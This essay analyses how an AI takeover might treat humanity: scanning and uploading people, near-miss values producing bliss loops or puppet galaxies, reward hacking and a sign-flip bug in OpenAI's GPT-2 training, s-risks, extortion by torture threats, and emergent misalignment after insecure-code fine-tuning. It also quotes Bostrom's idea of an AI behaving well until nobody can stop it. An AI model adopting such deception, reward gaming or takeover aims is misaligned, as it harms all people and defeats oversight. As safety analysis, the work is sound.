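| List of synapses | 1 petabyte | 8 × 10²⁴ bytes | About 1,300 tonnes |
| Raw brain images | 1.9 million petabytes | 1.5 × 10³¹ bytes | About 2.4 billion tonnes |

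Storing even the raw images would take less carbon than people mine as coal in a year. Nobody knows how much detail a faithful copy requires, so the list of synapses might not be enough, but an AI could make the list a thousand times longer and still fit it in a volume the size of a small hill.

Simulating everyone would take more resources than storing them. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, roughly as many as one H100, a widely used AI chip. Eight billion H100s would draw about 5.6 terawatts, a little over a quarter of humanity's present energy use. Memory would be a much tighter limit than speed, because an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes and a petabyte would fill 12,500 of them. An AI would presumably build more suitable hardware. A Dyson swarm would collect nearly 70 trillion times as much power as the eight billion chips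 would use.

All of this amounts to far less than a trillionth of the reachable universe, which would be a billion stars. Greenblatt's figure makes more sense as an allowance for a delay of a little under two days. To scan everyone in that time, the AI would have to scan about 46,000 brains a second. If each brain occupied a robot for an hour, this would take about 170 million robots. The AI could scan more slowly if it preserved the brains' structure with chemicals and scanned them later, or if it scanned people while its factories grew somewhere else.

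### How far brain emulation has got

Scientists have complete wiring maps for only a few very small animals. They have mapped the brains of several adult fruit flies, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes the full map of a male fly's brain. A fully checked map of a larval zebrafish is due next, followed by part of a mouse brain. Google Research says modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

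The 2025 mouse map is the largest map of mammalian brain tissue that shows both wiring and activity. According to the Allen Institute, scientists recorded signals in the tissue while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into thousands of extremely thin slices and photographed them. The map contains more than half a billion connections, according to Princeton Engineering. It covers less than 1% of the mouse's brain, and a human brain is more than a million times as large as the mapped piece.

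Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map of an animal's nervous system, a worm's, cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

A wiring map is also not enough to run a brain. Most maps leave out the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts, and nobody can yet work out what a neuron does from its shape and connections alone. Nobody has recorded every signal from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Computer models have reached roughly the size of a human brain, but their neurons are greatly simplified, and most models omit the chemicals that change how whole regions behave. Zanichelli and colleagues say scientists do not know which of these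 details an emulation could do without.

A superintelligence could presumably do the engineering much faster than people, but it could not recover a memory that the scan did not contain. The more important uncertainty is whether the structure of a brain at one moment is enough to preserve memory and personality. There is some evidence that it is. In some heart operations, surgeons cool patients until their brains' electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* notes that long-term memory and personality mostly survive this. Short-term memories probably depend on activity that a scan would miss, so an upload might wake with no memory of the person's last moments.

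Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists to imagine an animal's brain perfectly preserved with chemicals and cold. The median estimate was 41% that the brain would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median estimate that someone could in theory build a successful emulation from such a brain was about 40%. Only about one in fourteen of the scientists contacted replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Their median date for a human emulation was around 2125, nearly a century after the robots in *AI 2027* scan everyone.

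If the sceptical group is right, an AI would have to record people's brains while they were alive and active, so it could not kill everyone first and preserve them afterwards.

### Whether an upload is the same person

Suppose an AI scans a woman called Maria, destroys her body, and runs a perfect upload that remembers her childhood and loves her children. Philosophers disagree about whether Maria would still be alive.

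The psychological view, which goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, holds that a chain of memories, intentions and character traits makes someone the same person over time. Maria's chain continues in the upload, so on this view she survives. If the AI stored her scan and never ran it, she would be like a patient who never wakes from a coma. The view faces a problem if the AI runs two uploads. Both have an equal claim to be Maria, but they are two different people, since one can be in pain while the other is asleep. Some philosophers answer that Maria survives only if there is just one upload, but it seems odd that her survival would depend on whether the AI had started a second copy in another building.

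On the bodily view, Maria is a living human animal who died when her body did, and the upload is a very good likeness of her. This view fits how most people would feel if the AI scanned Maria painlessly, left her unharmed, and came back a day later to kill her. Hearing that a copy was already running would hardly comfort her. The view has trouble with brain transplants, because most people think that if a surgeon moved Maria's brain into another body, she would go with it. Saying that a person is a living brain avoids this problem, but the upload still would not be Maria, because it has no living brain.

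In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we should care less about whether a copy is the same person. He imagined a machine that scans and destroys your body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He thought that once you know everything that happens to your body and mind, there may be no further fact about whether the replica is you. In his view, what matters is whether your psychology continues, and it can continue in two replicas at once even though you can't be identical to both. On this account, Maria would have most of what she wanted from survival whether the AI ran one upload of her or two. She would have less of it if the scan had lost ten years of her memories, because psychological connection comes in degrees.

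Parfit's position is a good answer to the puzzle about two copies. It does not make the scans in *AI 2027* look any better, because nobody runs them, and a stored scan does not continue anyone's mental life until it is run. The human-like creatures would not count as survivors on any of these views, because they have neither the bodies nor the memories of anyone who lived before 2030.

All this assumes that uploads are conscious. If they are not, running Maria's scan would continue her behaviour but not her experience, and most people would not call that survival. A successful emulation would not show whether uploads are conscious, because scientists would judge its success by its activity and behaviour.

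### Consent and the number of deaths

Greenblatt avoids choosing between these theories by counting an upload as a death only if the original person would object on reflection. They might object because they hold the bodily view or strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards.

Suppose an AI kills 8 billion people and scans them all. It runs 5 billion of the scans and leaves 3 billion in storage for good. Of the people it runs, 3 billion would accept this on reflection and 2 billion would not. On the bodily view, 8 billion people have died and humanity is extinct. On the psychological view, only the 3 billion in storage are lost. By Greenblatt's rule, humanity is not extinct, but the 2 billion who would not accept being run have died, and so have the 3 billion in storage, assuming a scan that is never run doesn't count as an upload. That makes 5 billion deaths.

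The rule becomes awkward over long periods. If the AI treated its uploads well for a century and then badly, people who would have accepted the first century might reject the whole arrangement. They would then count as deaths from the takeover, long after it happened.

Consent would also be hard to establish. If an AI gave people an hour to choose between a scan and death, choosing the scan would show only that they preferred it to dying. Asking the uploads later would be even less reliable, because an AI that can run a mind can also edit it to be grateful. Greenblatt's rule avoids this problem in principle because it depends on what the original person would have thought, but after a takeover the AI might be the only one able to find that out.

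Matolcsi's proposed rewards for AIs that spare people in simulations also treat uploads as worth less than living people. An AI would get ten planets for leaving everyone alone but only two for running them as uploads, and then only if their experiences resembled those of living people. This lower reward could tempt some AIs away from sparing people's bodies. Leaving aside delay, an AI that gives up the Earth to living people loses one planet if its world is real, while an AI that uploads them loses almost nothing. If q is the chance that it is in such a simulation, it does better by keeping people alive only when

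10q − (1 − q) > 2q,

which means that q must be more than 1/9. Without the smaller reward, 1/11 would have been enough. An AI that put the chance at 10% would have left people alone if uploads earned it nothing, but would now kill them and run the copies.

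## An AI that nearly shares human values and remakes people to fit

An AI that stored humanity as brain scans would have little use for people. Another AI might value people highly and still ruin their lives, because its goals for them differed from their own. Writers on AI safety call this a near miss, meaning that the AI's goals come close to human values but differ in some part that matters. Unlike a near miss in aviation, it does cause harm, and the harm may be worse because the goals came so close.

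### How an AI could come to want something about people

Language models are trained on people's writing and on people's ratings of their answers. Greenblatt suggests in his Redwood Research notes that this might lead an AI to develop preferences about people. Strong preferences of this kind would be more dangerous than faint goodwill, because they would give the AI a reason to interfere with people constantly.

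An early OpenAI experiment shows how a model can learn something close to, but not quite, what its developers want. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Paid labellers picked the best of four summaries, a separate network learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 was trained to score highly with that network. The researchers had told the labellers to mark down inaccurate summaries but had said nothing about copying. GPT-2 learned to copy whole sentences from the original, 98% of the time for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. The labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit.

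Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers just looked for copied sentences, because this was faster. The model still came close to the intended behaviour, since copied sentences are usually true, and 29 of the 30 news summaries the researchers checked were accurate. The gap between what the labellers rewarded and what the researchers wanted did no harm, because GPT-2 could only write text.

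### Approval, happiness and safety

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI achieves its assigned goal in a way its makers would hate. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, discusses some of Bostrom's examples. In one, programmers tell an AI to make people smile, expecting jokes, and it paralyses everyone's face in a permanent grin. Each rule they add blocks only one method, so if they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles instead.

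Bostrom imagined programmers writing down an AI's goals. Developers now mostly train goals into AIs, so a similar failure would begin with whatever they reward.

A chatbot company might reward its AI when users praise an answer. During training, the AI gets praise mostly by being helpful, since users can withhold it, and it comes to want people to express approval. Once it rules the world, it has faster ways to get praise than helping people. A satisfied user might praise it 20 times a day. If the AI rewired that person's brain to produce a word of praise every three seconds for 16 hours a day, it would get praise 19,200 times a day. It might then work out that praise doesn't require most of what makes up a person, and replace people with simpler beings that only give praise, much like the altered creatures in *AI 2027*.

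Happiness is harder to reward, because developers can't observe it directly. A company that makes an AI companion might rely on a daily questionnaire and a wristband that tracks heart rate and sleep. In training, the readings improve when the AI helps people to rest or make friends. Its actions after a takeover depend on the exact goal it learned. If the goal is good readings, it can fill in the questionnaires itself and doesn't need people. If the goal is the pleasant feelings that usually produce good readings, it could, as Bostrom suggested, implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of everyone's brain, leaving them in a permanent "bliss loop". People would be alive and feel wonderful, but they would never again care about anything else.

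Even a goal of keeping people safe could be dangerous. The makers of a robot carer might penalise it whenever somebody in its care gets hurt, so that it learns the goal of minimising injuries and deaths. In a care home, it would mop up spills and check for allergies. With unlimited power, it could sedate everyone in padded rooms and feed them through tubes, because cooking, sport and travel all injure people. It would also have a reason to prevent births, because every new person will eventually die. Stopping all births would limit future deaths to the 8.2 billion people alive today, while 63 more years of births at the current rate of about 130 million a year would double that number.

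Under Greenblatt's definition of death, people with rewired brains or electrodes would probably count as dead, but people in padded rooms might not. A takeover could therefore leave everyone alive by his definition, but living in ways they would not have chosen.

A superintelligence would know that its makers had not meant any of this, but it need not care. Bostrom suggests that it might study their intentions only so that it could behave well until nobody could stop it. Danaher notes that critics such as Richard Loosemore think the problem assumes a style of AI that developers need not build. They have a point about literal-mindedness, since a current chatbot asked to make someone smile will tell a joke. But GPT-2 started copying because the labellers rewarded copying, and a better understanding of language would not have changed that.

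### Whether a small error ruins everything

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that an AI with 90% of human values need not produce 90% of a good future. He described minds that have almost every human value but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. A mind that valued the feelings of love and discovery, but not real lovers or discoveries, might spend eternity having those feelings about nothing. A mind that did not value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky was not sure this was possible. In a later passage that Danaher quotes, he compared a goal system to his phone number, since dialing nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach someone who is 90% similar to him.

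A mind that doesn't get bored has no reason to regard repetition as a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution happened to give humans a taste for novelty for its own sake, and that most possible minds would explore only as much as was useful and then stick with the best thing they had found.

Whether he is right depends partly on how values combine. Suppose a good future needs ten things, and an AI provides nine in full and none of the tenth. If their values add, the future is 90% as good as it could be, but if they multiply, it is worth nothing. Consciousness probably multiplies, because most people would see no value in a rich and varied life that nobody experienced. A sense of humour seems more like something that adds. Carlsmith reports a related objection from the researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples are all rather specific ways for values to differ slightly from human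 ones. They are good evidence that some small errors would be disastrous, but poor evidence that most would be.

Carlsmith also sets out a more general argument, called extremal Goodhart. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. In familiar situations, a slightly wrong goal may agree well with the right one. A powerful AI searches through much stranger options, where the two goals may be unrelated. The option that scores best on the wrong goal may then be no better than a random one.

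Suppose an AI is choosing among possible futures whose real values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Its scores match the real values, except that one future in 100,000 has a flaw that adds between 1,000 and 2,000 points to its score. If the AI looks at 100 futures, there is a 99.9% chance that none has the flaw, and it picks one worth about 9.9. If it looks at a million, about ten will have the flaw, and it will almost certainly pick one of those. The real value of its pick will then be about 5 on average, the same as if it had picked at random.

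This happens only because some of the errors are enormous. If the flaw never added more than one point, the winner out of a million would be worth at least about 9. Brain electrodes produce an enormous error because they raise measured happiness far above anything in ordinary life. The argument is therefore most convincing for goals an AI can satisfy by tampering with people. Carlsmith thinks anyone who relies on the argument needs to say a lot more about when and why the right and wrong goals diverge.

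### Galaxies of puppets

Soares's 2023 parable about an AI of this kind appears in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky. An AI engineer doubts that an AI's values would be simple, and finds this reassuring because the engineer values complexity. At that moment the AI becomes superintelligent. It burns everyone on Earth and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, then takes apart other stars, including those of young alien civilisations. It uses the material to fill galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped figures dance in ways that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. No two puppets say the same thing, so the shows have the complexity the engineer valued. But no one is watching them, and the AI, which never had feelings, has long since had itself taken apart.

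Soares assumes without argument that nobody is there to experience the shows. An AI might well leave feelings out if they made the puppets less efficient. But if lifelike behaviour requires some feeling, or if training had made the AI prefer real emotion, its galaxies would contain vast numbers of conscious beings whose welfare it had never considered.

### When a near miss is worse than a complete miss

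An AI that only wants paperclips would probably make few minds like ours, because it has little use for them, while an AI that nearly shares human values might make trillions. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, thinks it plausible that many such near misses would therefore cause far more suffering than an AI whose values are nothing like ours.

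In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In another, which he hopes is unrealistic, the AI has a perfect description of human values, but a cosmic ray or a programming error puts a minus sign in front of it. The AI then works to bring about whatever people hate most, and the result would be worse the more precisely people had described their values.

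Tomasik gives a real case in which a tiny error reversed a message and caused harm that pure gibberish would not have. In 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email that appeared to be a security warning from Google. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. One of them meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account.

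He concludes that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people get better at giving AIs human values, because only partial success produces an AI whose goals are close to ours but still wrong. Further alignment research could therefore raise or lower this risk, depending on how far along we already are.

A reversal would be especially bad for people who want to reduce suffering. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering physically possible, an AI that opposed suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while a reversed one would create the full amount. A chance of reversal above one in a million would then outweigh all the suffering the AI could have prevented. Someone who only wanted more happiness would have much less to fear from a reversal, because most futures contain very little happiness compared with how much there could be. Tomasik calls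 this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern about suffering does more harm than good.

He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall. An AI with mostly human values might at least avoid creating the worst agony, whereas nothing in an indifferent AI's values would stop it from simulating people in unbearable pain if that helped with its calculations. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer conscious beings than people would have. The case for fearing near misses more than anything else therefore depends largely on how likely a reversal is.

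### Keeping a goal away from its opposite

Developers could try to design AIs so that no small error turns a goal into its opposite. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky calls a risk hyperexistential if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI built to maximise V, an exact description of human values, could end up maximising −V because of a single sign error. It may also be open to blackmail, because V defines the worst thing anyone could threaten to do.

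One possible fix is for developers to make the AI believe that the worst thing in the world is a harmless object, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the AI's goal were then reversed, it would cover the universe with this paper. Yudkowsky expects this decoy to fail, because the AI would realise that the only reason anyone would make such paper was that the AI hated it. The AI would therefore leave the decoy out of its successor's goals.

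Yudkowsky prefers to keep any description of fates worse than death out of an early AI's goal. Developers would build the AI for limited tasks, and the people labelling outcomes for it would give death and everything worse the same label, "bad", so reversing the goal would not single out torture. He thinks this is feasible because fates worse than death are a small target, whereas any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) similarly argues that avoiding some outcomes is easier than achieving one very specific outcome.

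The proposal is hard to apply to language models because they are trained on human writing, which describes what people dread. Even if developers leave torture out of what they reward or penalise, the model will still have learned what it is.

### OpenAI's sign error

A reversal of this kind has already happened on a small scale. Ziegler and colleagues were also training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive and happy way. A reward made the model favour text that the labellers would like, and a penalty kept it from drifting too far from natural language. Let ρ(y) be the original model's probability of writing a continuation y, r(y) its predicted rating, and β the strength of the penalty. An ideally trained model would write y with a probability proportional to

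ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose two continuations are equally likely at first and have ratings of 2 and −2. If β is 1, the final odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favour of the higher-rated one.

When the researchers reorganised their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. A flipped reward would usually have produced nonsense, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The model was therefore trained towards the lowest ratings while still writing natural language, as if −r(y) had replaced r(y) in the formula and the odds were now 55 to 1 in favour of the worse continuation. The researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

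The incident supports Yudkowsky's advice about labels. The instructions had singled out explicit text as especially bad, and the reversed model produced that kind of text. If the labellers had treated explicit text as no worse than gloomy text, the model would have been less likely to produce it.

The sign error in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment is much weaker evidence that somebody will build a superintelligence with a reversed goal. They called the output "maximally bad", but it was only the kind of text their labellers rated lowest, and the model could not act on it. A reversed goal would produce the worst possible world only if the original goal had described human values almost perfectly, so the error would have to occur in an AI that its developers had otherwise got right.

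People would also have to miss the error. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the incident, one commenter gave less than a one in a million chance that an AI that learned from scratch with a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed, since it would misbehave while it was still too weak to hide it. Another commenter found this partly convincing and lowered their estimate of such a catastrophe from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000. They still worried that a future AI might learn faster than expected or that its developers might be grossly negligent.

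The more optimistic commenter assumed that an AI's abilities and goals develop together. But a language model gains most of its knowledge before developers shape its behaviour, so a reversed reward could act on a model that was already very capable. Anyone watching would probably still see its behaviour get worse. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller stop a training run, just as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to halt production.

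### Why close might be good enough

Carlsmith tests the fragility argument by applying it to humans. Some of his friends would be content with a future that repeated the best experiences forever, or one in which people lived in machines that gave them perfect illusions. If slightly different values lead to worthless futures, then Yudkowsky should consider these friends no better than paperclip makers, and most of us may have to think the same of one another. We might even have to distrust our future selves, since reading a book could change our values a little.

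He does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans, despite their different values, would use a superintelligence's power to create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If those differences wouldn't ruin the future, small differences between human and AI values might not ruin it either. However, people share genes, bodies and basic instincts, so even an AI that seemed close to us might differ from us more than we differ from one another.

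Carlsmith also asks whether developers could give AIs desires that can be fully satisfied, which would remove much of the incentive to pursue them to extremes. An AI that wanted only a fixed amount of praise might get it from a few thousand volunteers and have no reason to alter anyone's mind.

Greenblatt doubts for a different reason that an AI would remake the people now alive. He expects that an AI that thought carefully about its goals would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of these particular people. He guesses there is about an 8% chance that AIs would cause many deaths because they actively wanted to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and a 4% chance that this would cause extinction.

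If he is right, people are less likely to spend their lives in a bliss loop, but they are not necessarily safe. An AI that lost interest in them would need some other reason to spare them, and its mistakes about happiness or approval would affect whatever beings it made instead. Reflection might rid an AI of a disturbing fixation on people, but it could also make an AI's values worse. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, suggest that arguments that cast doubt on human values because evolution shaped them could drastically change what an AI values. An AI that began by wanting roughly what we want might then reason its way into a near miss.

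## Outcomes worse than extinction

An AI whose values are far from human ones could still cause suffering on an enormous scale. It might create minds because they are useful to it, even though they suffer, or torment people to get something from a rival. It might also pursue the suffering of others as a goal in itself.

Researchers call the danger of such a future an s-risk, short for suffering risk. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines it as a risk of severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Brian Tomasik had already written about how AI and space settlement could multiply suffering. Tobias Baumann later sorted s-risks by cause, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* follows his scheme. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other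 goal, while agential s-risks involve suffering that someone causes on purpose. Natural s-risks involve suffering that no agent causes, such as that of wild animals on other planets.

Even a tiny proportion of miserable lives could amount to an s-risk. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion lived in torment, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, roughly 85,000 times the number of people who have ever lived. Counting animals would raise the threshold for an s-risk, but a ruling AI could have 10²¹ stars. An s-risk could occur even if all the other minds were happy and the people who survived the takeover lived comfortably on Earth. Sotala and Gloor treat a future in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones as a separate and worse outcome, and as worse still if this is true over the whole of history.

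### Suffering as a by-product

An indifferent AI would need vast numbers of workers, and some of them might be able to suffer. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain guides behaviour, and that evolution may have arrived at it because it was the simplest solution. A simple mining robot could avoid damage by backing away whenever a sensor reading crossed some threshold, but a more flexible one might need a signal that seized and held its attention until it had dealt with the problem, which sounds a lot like pain. Tomasik uses the term "suffering subroutines" for parts of a larger system that suffer in this way.

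The AI might also leave happiness out of the minds it designs. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away when afraid, while positive emotions encourage us to play, explore and make friends. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI that wanted obedient workers would have little use for play or friendship. This is speculative, because the theory is about humans and an AI could design minds that evolution could not have produced.

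An AI's research could also cause suffering. Bostrom discusses an AI that simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, studies them in various situations and then deletes them. He calls this mind crime. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI might also simulate the evolution of life on other planets, to predict what kinds of civilisation it could meet. An accurate simulation could contain many generations of animals that starved or were eaten, and relieving their suffering would make the results less accurate.

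For any of this to happen, software must be able to suffer, which philosophers dispute. Minds that suffer must also be more useful to the AI than painless ones, or at least easier to make. An AI might rarely create suffering by accident if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, but it could hardly avoid doing so if very simple programs can suffer. Most of the victims would be new digital minds, although an AI that found one person's uploaded mind useful could run many copies of it.

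The slight goodwill that might save humanity would do much less for these minds. If painless workers were 1% less efficient, using them would reduce the AI's total future output by 1%. That is almost 600 million times what the AI would lose by delaying its expansion for a month to keep everyone alive. The AI might also care about humans but not about software. But if painless workers were just as efficient, even very slight concern would be enough for the AI to use them.

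Factory farming shows how suffering can grow without anyone wanting it. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the number of land animals people kill for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Sotala and Gloor report one reply, that people are "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising animals, the same desire for efficiency would end factory farming, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves. A superintelligence should be very good at finding efficient methods, but this is reassuring only if the most efficient workers turn out not to suffer.

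Thompson argues that a patient AI would avoid cruelty that reduced its workers' output. But Bostrom points out that happy minds may not always be the most productive, and that anxious ones might sometimes work harder. The economist Robin Hanson expects hard-working uploads to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument depends on economic pressure happening to favor wellbeing.

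### Threats

An AI that doesn't care about suffering could also cause it on purpose. Suppose one AI, A, wants resources from another, B, which does care about suffering. A threatens to create many minds in agony unless B hands over 10 units of resources. Carrying out the threat would use up 1 unit of A's resources and be as bad for B as losing 30.

| | B pays if threatened | B refuses to pay |
|---|---|---|
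| A threatens and will carry it out | A gains 10, B loses 10 | A loses 1, B loses 30, and the minds suffer |
| A makes no threat | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

If A can still change its mind after B refuses, it has no reason to spend a unit on torture, so B can ignore the threat. If A has committed to carrying out the threat and B knows this, B does better by giving in. If instead B has committed to refusing and A knows this, A does better by not making the threat. The minds suffer only if A has committed to the threat and B has committed to refusing.

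A may take that chance because carrying out the threat costs it so little. If B refuses with probability p, A gains on average when

10(1 − p) > p,

which is true as long as p is less than 10/11, or about 91%. So an AI could rationally make threats that it expected to fail nine times out of ten, and would have to carry out each time they failed.

B might refuse in order to discourage threats, as many supporters of logical decision theory recommend. Suppose A would always threaten a B that pays, but would threaten a B that refuses only one time in five. B then loses 0.2 × 30 = 6 units on average if it refuses, compared with 10 if it pays. Refusing is better for B and makes threats rarer, but it leads to a one-in-five chance of mass suffering that would not have happened if B had paid.

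Threatening to torture people can only influence a powerful agent that cares about suffering. An AI that cared only about paperclips would ignore such a threat. An AI that ruled the reachable universe alone would have nobody to threaten, at least until it met aliens or became involved in acausal trade. The most likely targets would be other civilisations' AIs, or a rival AI on Earth that had kept some human values.

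The victims could be living people if the target of a threat cared about them in particular. Otherwise, an AI could create and torment new minds in far larger numbers. In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt says it is unclear why anyone would bother to harm "this powerless group of humans".

### Why capable agents might still fight

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that even superintelligences could let a negotiation end in disaster, although a war usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. An agent has to choose its strategy before it knows what the other side will do, so a risk can be worth taking at the time even if it later turns out badly.

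Private information is one obstacle to a peaceful settlement. Suppose two AIs could fight over some resources, and that a war would destroy 20% of them. A knows it has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the total from fighting. B believes the odds are even, so it expects 40%. Since 64% and 40% add up to 104%, no peaceful split gives both AIs what they expect from fighting. A could tell B its true odds, but B would expect to hear the same thing from a bluffing AI. They could avoid the war if A could prove its strength, but A might have to reveal its weapons or plans to do so.

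The other obstacle is early commitment. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. DiGiovanni argues that AIs could be similarly tempted to commit to a demand before learning the other side's, because once they know it, they may have to give way. More intelligence doesn't obviously help, since the problem comes from the other agent rather than from nature.

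A common proposal is to insist on a fair share and reject greedier offers often enough to make greed unprofitable. If the fair split is 50–50 and the other side demands 80%, you could accept 60% of the time. Assuming it gets nothing when you refuse, it can then expect only 48%, less than the 50% it would get by being fair. DiGiovanni replies that this works only if the other side adjusts its demand to your policy. It may have already committed to its demand, hoping that you would adjust to it. In that case, the two of you fight 40% of the time.

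Yudkowsky has suggested a gentler procedure, in which each side answers a refusal with an offer that is worse for itself and very slightly worse for the other, until they agree. Neither side gains by starting with a greedy demand. But an AI confident that its opponent will back down has a reason not to take part. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and objects only to arguments that treat this as guaranteed.

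### Surrogate goals

Baumann proposed a way to make failed threats harmless. An AI that cares about suffering would give itself a surrogate goal, an extra goal that matters to nobody else. For example, it might come to dislike platinum spheres of one exact size as much as it dislikes suffering. Anyone who wanted to threaten it could then threaten to make spheres rather than to cause suffering.

In the game above, A could threaten to make enough platinum spheres to be as bad for B as losing 30 units. If this also used up 1 unit, every number in the table would stay the same, so A would have no reason to prefer the old threat. But if B refused and A carried out the threat, the universe would contain a lot of spheres and no additional suffering.

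The surrogate goal works only if B really minds the spheres. If B were pretending, and A could tell, A would go back to threatening torture. B also has to give in to both kinds of threat equally often. If B gave in less readily to threats to make spheres, A would do better by threatening suffering, and if B gave in more readily, it would invite more threats. Finally, A has to know about the surrogate goal, which may be difficult if the two AIs have never met.

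An AI that cares about suffering would have more reason to keep a surrogate goal than Yudkowsky's decoy, since the surrogate goal protects the minds that a blackmailer would otherwise threaten. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later generalized surrogate goals to what they call safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave nobody worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. DiGiovanni considers this the most promising candidate he knows of for solving bargaining problems but doesn't think it is certain to work.

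A surrogate goal gives an AI something harmless to care about, so that anyone trying to extort it will threaten that instead of threatening to cause suffering. This would not work against an AI that wanted suffering for its own sake, since it would have no interest in the harmless target.

### AIs that want to harm

Training might produce such an AI in several ways besides a near miss. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that training could favour spite, meaning a willingness to accept a loss to make someone else lose more. Suppose developers train two AIs against each other and reward the one that finishes with more points. An AI that spends 1 point to destroy 3 of its rival's points improves its lead by 2, so training encourages this. An AI could also learn a desire for revenge from human writing.

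Paul Christiano doubts that spite would be common. In the discussion of Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that evolution put far more pressure on humans to be spiteful than machine learning puts on AIs, and asked what an AI would gain from spite in training. If an AI did make threats, he expected it to do so mostly as a means to an end. A commenter replied that developers might train AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or give them a sense of justice that included a wish to punish.

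Neither route fully explains how an AI would come to cause an s-risk. An AI that learned to lower a rival's score would not necessarily want conscious beings to suffer, and it might stop once it had no rivals. To cause an s-risk, it would have to want suffering for its own sake, keep that desire as it reflected on its goals, and gain enough power to act on it. An AI with a grudge would most obviously target living people, but it would have to create many more minds to cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

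### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

An experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025 is evidence that ordinary training can produce a malicious character. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It argued for enslaving or eradicating humans, praised Nazis, and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

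The rate depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that it rose to 65% when the questions contained cues resembling the coding task.

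Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, nor did a model trained on the same insecure code when users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and it seemed to matter that the model was harming someone who trusted it.

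Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). One of their prompts asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would find the person, make them "beg for their life" and then shoot them.

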